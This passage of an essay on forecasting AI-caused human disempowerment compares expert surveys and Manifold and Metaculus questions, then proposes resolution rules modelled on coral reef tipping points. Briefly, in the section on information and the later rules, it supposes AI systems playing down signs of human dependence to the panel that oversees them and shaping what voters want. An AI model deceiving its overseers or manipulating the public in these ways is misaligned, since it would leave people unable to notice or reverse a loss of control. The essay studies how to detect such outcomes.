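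The answer would also depend on who was asked. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 22-person project in which experts worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A sceptical group, made up mainly of forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. The simple average of the two figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. A panel's choice of averaging method could therefore change its headline figure about sixfold.

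The wording of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an earlier survey on human extinction by the same institute. When asked for a percentage, people gave a median of 5%. When asked for a "1 in X" chance, with examples of other unlikely events, they gave an answer of roughly 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

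#### Information and freedom to speak

Unlike coral scientists, a panel on disempowerment might get its information from the thing it was assessing, because it might use AI to search records, summarise evidence and draft its report. If the AI played down signs of dependence, the panel might not notice. The panel would need some evidence that AI had not filtered, such as interviews and original documents, and someone would also have to plant errors to test whether its members noticed them.

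Members would also have to be free to say what they found. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post announcing that he was leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. People inside the companies can evidently still criticise them in public. If they later fell silent, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the danger had passed or they were no longer free to speak.

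#### Too late to help, or false because it helped

A correct declaration would be of little use, because by definition people could no longer realistically avert the outcome. At most, they could prepare for it or try to negotiate better treatment. If the declaration were wrong, it could persuade people to give up while they still had a chance. As with reefs and ice sheets, warning that the point is close requires far less certainty than declaring it passed.

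A declaration could also change the outcome, because voters and governments, unlike an ice sheet, might react to it. If it led them to take back control, it would have been false when the panel made it. But it might instead lead them to stop trying and lose influence they could have kept.

A panel that reports a probability has to allow for how people will respond to it. Suppose the chance that people never regain their influence is 90% if the panel publishes nothing, and that every 10 percentage points in the published figure prompt enough action to lower the chance by 5 points. If the panel publishes 90%, the chance falls to 45%. The only figure that stays correct once published is 60%, because 90 − 0.5 × 60 = 60. Nobody could estimate the public's response that precisely, but the panel should at least say whether its figure allows for one.

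### How existing questions define disempowerment

In a survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half the respondents said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the framing. The question combines two very different outcomes, so the answers do not show how much of the 5% is disempowerment. The question also provides no way to establish later whether disempowerment has happened.

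In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) made a much more precise attempt. They interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned the events these people would find most informative about AI risk into 75 questions. One is whether AI will cause "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. Any one of five events would make the answer Yes, and Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* describes them in full.

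| What AI systems do in one country | People affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze financial assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year |
| Stop citizens of a liberal democracy from voting | At least 5% of those of voting age | One national election |
| Restrict travel or movement | More than 3% of residents | 3 months |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population | 3 months |
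| Legally restrict access to some housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | 1 year |

These events are easy to check, but they are not what most people mean by disempowerment. For comparison, Manifold mentions that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20, equivalent to about 1.2% of the population. If AI had made those decisions, each account had belonged to a different person and the freezes had lasted a year, the question would have resolved Yes, even though the banks could have switched the software off. It would resolve No for a country whose ministers always did what AI advised, as long as the AI restricted nobody. One Manifold user objected that "administrative disempowerment" sounds more like AI taking over a national government.

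Manifold's users have put the chance at 34%. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, 16 forecasters put it at 7.9% in early 2025. McCaslin and colleagues found the question unusually informative. It scored 3.55% of the maximum on their scale, compared with 0.28% for the highest-scoring popular question from existing platforms. But the scale measures how much an answer would change people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100, so a high score doesn't mean the question captures disempowerment.

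Most other forecasts don't cover the subject. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about mass deaths, expensive accidents, cybercrime and democracies becoming authoritarian. The question on democracy is the closest to it. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. An established index will determine the outcome, but it measures how people govern one another and doesn't track whether people are still in charge.

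The same survey shows how literally forecasters have to apply a question's conditions. One question was when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US order of 12 June did not count because Anthropic had already released the two models.

Some forecasting questions rely on people's later opinions to settle them. The creator of *Which AI future will we get?*, a market on Manifold, plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to resolving it. Traders would then profit by predicting one another, regardless of what had happened in the world. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to make subjective decisions where no other source exists, which would at least separate the judges from the traders.

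Forecasts of what a panel will say are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panellists would later describe AI progress as "rapid", and first reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability. It corrected the wording after criticism, as *Introducing LEAP* records. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", they would put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero, not 23%.

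### A question that could be resolved

None of these questions tests whether people could regain what they had lost. A better one might ask, "By the end of 2045, will people in Britain have lost effective influence over their government's decisions, with no realistic way to regain it?" It could have these rules:

1. Auditors plant faulty AI decisions in five public services every year. The indicator is met when human reviewers miss more than half of the faults in at least three services, two years in a row.
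2. Parliament then orders those services back under human decision-making, with enough money and two years to do it. The reversal fails if people still decide fewer than half of the cases at the end. It also fails if most voters want such an order in two polls a year apart and nobody gives it within two more years.
3. The failure lasts ten years, and at least one further attempt fails during that time.
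4. A panel of 15 then reports the probability that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Five members are known to be worried about AI, five are known sceptics and five have taken no position. None takes money from AI companies. The question resolves at the median probability, and the panel publishes every member's estimate.
5. Every year, foreign auditors feed the panel some false AI-generated evidence and ask its members in private whether they can dissent. If the panel misses most of the false evidence, if its members can't speak freely or if it no longer exists, the question is void.

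The question resolves No if the indicator is never met or if a reversal succeeds. It is void if the indicator is met but nobody tests a reversal in time.

The figures are choices, like a perplexity limit, because no theory shows that missing half the faults is worse than missing a third. The indicator is only meant to start the process. Even if reviewers failed the first two audits in 2027 and 2028 and Parliament acted at the start of 2029, the panel could not report before 2041. The question would be more useful before then, because forecasters could change their estimates after each audit and attempt at reversal.

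The polls are meant to catch officials who would never give the order. They fail if AI has also shaped what voters want, because voters would then not demand an order. The question would therefore be void in the kind of society it is most important to identify.

Void outcomes would also distort the forecasts. Suppose the true chance of disempowerment is 10%, and a trustworthy panel survives in 20% of the futures where it happens and 90% of the futures where it doesn't. A panel would then survive to give a valid outcome in 83% of all futures, but disempowerment would have happened in only 2% of all futures with a surviving panel. Even if every surviving panel judged correctly, only 2.4% of valid outcomes (2 out of 83) would be Yes. Most platforms' scoring encourages forecasters to ignore void outcomes, and a forecaster who did so would be correct to answer 2.4%, even though the true chance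 of disempowerment was 10%. The organisers should therefore run a second question on whether a trustworthy panel will still exist. In this example the chance that it won't is 17%, and a rise in that figure would also be a warning.

### The same rules applied to reefs

The 2025 judgement on coral reefs shows which parts of the template work for a climate system.

| Part of the question | Version for reefs | Result |
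|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Warming exceeds 1.2°C | Met, at about 1.4°C |
| Failed reversal | Warming falls below 1.2°C and coral does not recover | Stalls: nobody has cooled the planet |
| Persistence | Coral covers less than about 10% of reefs for ten years | Not met: 25.8% worldwide in 2024 |
| Panel | Reef scientists with different views give a probability | Possible now |
| Rule for an untrustworthy panel | Scientists lack independent data or can't speak freely | Not needed |

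The reef question would meet its first condition immediately but not its second. If nobody had cooled the planet by 2045, the question would be void even if most reefs had died. With the AI question, people could try a reversal next year, but they have no estimated threshold to start from, and they might not be able to trust the panel at the end.

A panel on reefs would still be worth having before then. Neither the Exeter scientists nor the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network gave a probability that reefs could still recover if the world cooled, and a panel with members from both groups could ask for one.

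Cool years between heatwaves could stand in for global cooling as a test of whether coral grows back. After the third global bleaching event, the world's coral cover rose by 6% in two years, so the question would have resolved No. A question about the Caribbean alone would come closer to resolving Yes. Coral covered only 7.1% of the region's reefs in 2024, and if cover stays below 10%, the region could meet the ten-year condition by 2034. The answer would then depend mostly on whether its coral grows back during the next run of cool years.
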